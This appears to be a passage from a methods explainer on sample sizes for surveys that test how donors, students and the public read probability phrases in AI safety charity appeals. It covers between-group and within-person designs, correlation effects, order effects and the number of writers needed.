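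In Kucharski's quiz, according to Thimons, the standard deviation was 18.2 points for "could happen" and 17.7 for "might happen", so 18 is a reasonable assumption. To detect a difference of 5 points, the study needs

n = 2 × 18² × 2.8² / 5² ≈ 203

people in each group, or about 400 in total. The number rises steeply for smaller differences.

| Difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
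| 3 points | 564 |
| 5 points | 203 |
| 10 points | 51 |
| 20 points | 13 |

A study needs more people when the phrase is more ambiguous. Thimons gives a standard deviation of 20.5 points for "realistic possibility", so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 264 people in each group.

Testing the two wordings separately on donors, students and the public would take about 1,200 people, which is still too few to tell whether the wordings affect donors and students differently. If the gap between the wordings is 5 points among students and 10 among donors, researchers would need about 400 people per wording in each audience to detect that 5-point difference, or 1,600 people for those two audiences alone.

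A small survey can show whether readers take a writer's forecast to be higher than she meant. If she means 20% and readers average 40%, about ten readers would usually be enough to show the overestimate. A charity could ask outside guests at one staff lunch, though guests at an AI charity's lunch may not interpret the forecast as its donors would.

### When donors are scarce

Four hundred students are fairly easy to find, but few AI safety charities could persuade 400 major donors to fill in a survey. A within-person comparison, in which every donor reads both wordings, needs far fewer people. Some donors give higher numbers than others to every phrase, but researchers can largely cancel out this difference by subtracting each donor's answer to one wording from their answer to the other.

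The total number of donors needed is then

n = 2σ²(1 − ρ)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where ρ is the correlation between people's answers to the two wordings. If ρ is 0, a person's answer to one wording doesn't help to predict his answer to the other. If it is close to 1, those who give a high number to one nearly always give a high number to the other. With σ at 18 and δ at 5 points, the formula gives these totals:

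| Correlation | Donors needed in total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 203 |
| 0.3 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 102 |
| 0.7 | 61 |

Because each donor answers twice, the study needs half as many donors as two separate groups would, even if each donor's two answers are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs a quarter as many. Every participant in Kucharski's quiz rated all 19 phrases, so researchers could calculate realistic correlations from his data before recruiting anyone.

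The drawback of showing a donor both wordings is that he may compare them. After answering 40% for "a chance", he may feel obliged to go higher for "a serious chance", even if he would have answered 40% for either phrase alone. Other donors may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Researchers can put unrelated questions between the two wordings or wait two weeks, and should vary which wording comes first. They can also compare only the first answers, which the second wording can't have influenced, but with 100 donors this would detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

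A foundation with five trustees is too small for any of this, but it can ask each trustee to write down a probability after reading an appeal, and then ask the charity for its own.

Writers may be the scarcest participants. Suppose the average overstatement varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 20 points. With thousands of readers, a study could measure six sentences precisely, but its estimate for AI safety writing in general would still be uncertain by at least 16 points either way. With 40 sentences, the margin would fall to about 6 points. Once a study has a few hundred readers, its organisers should focus on persuading more writers to disclose what they meant.
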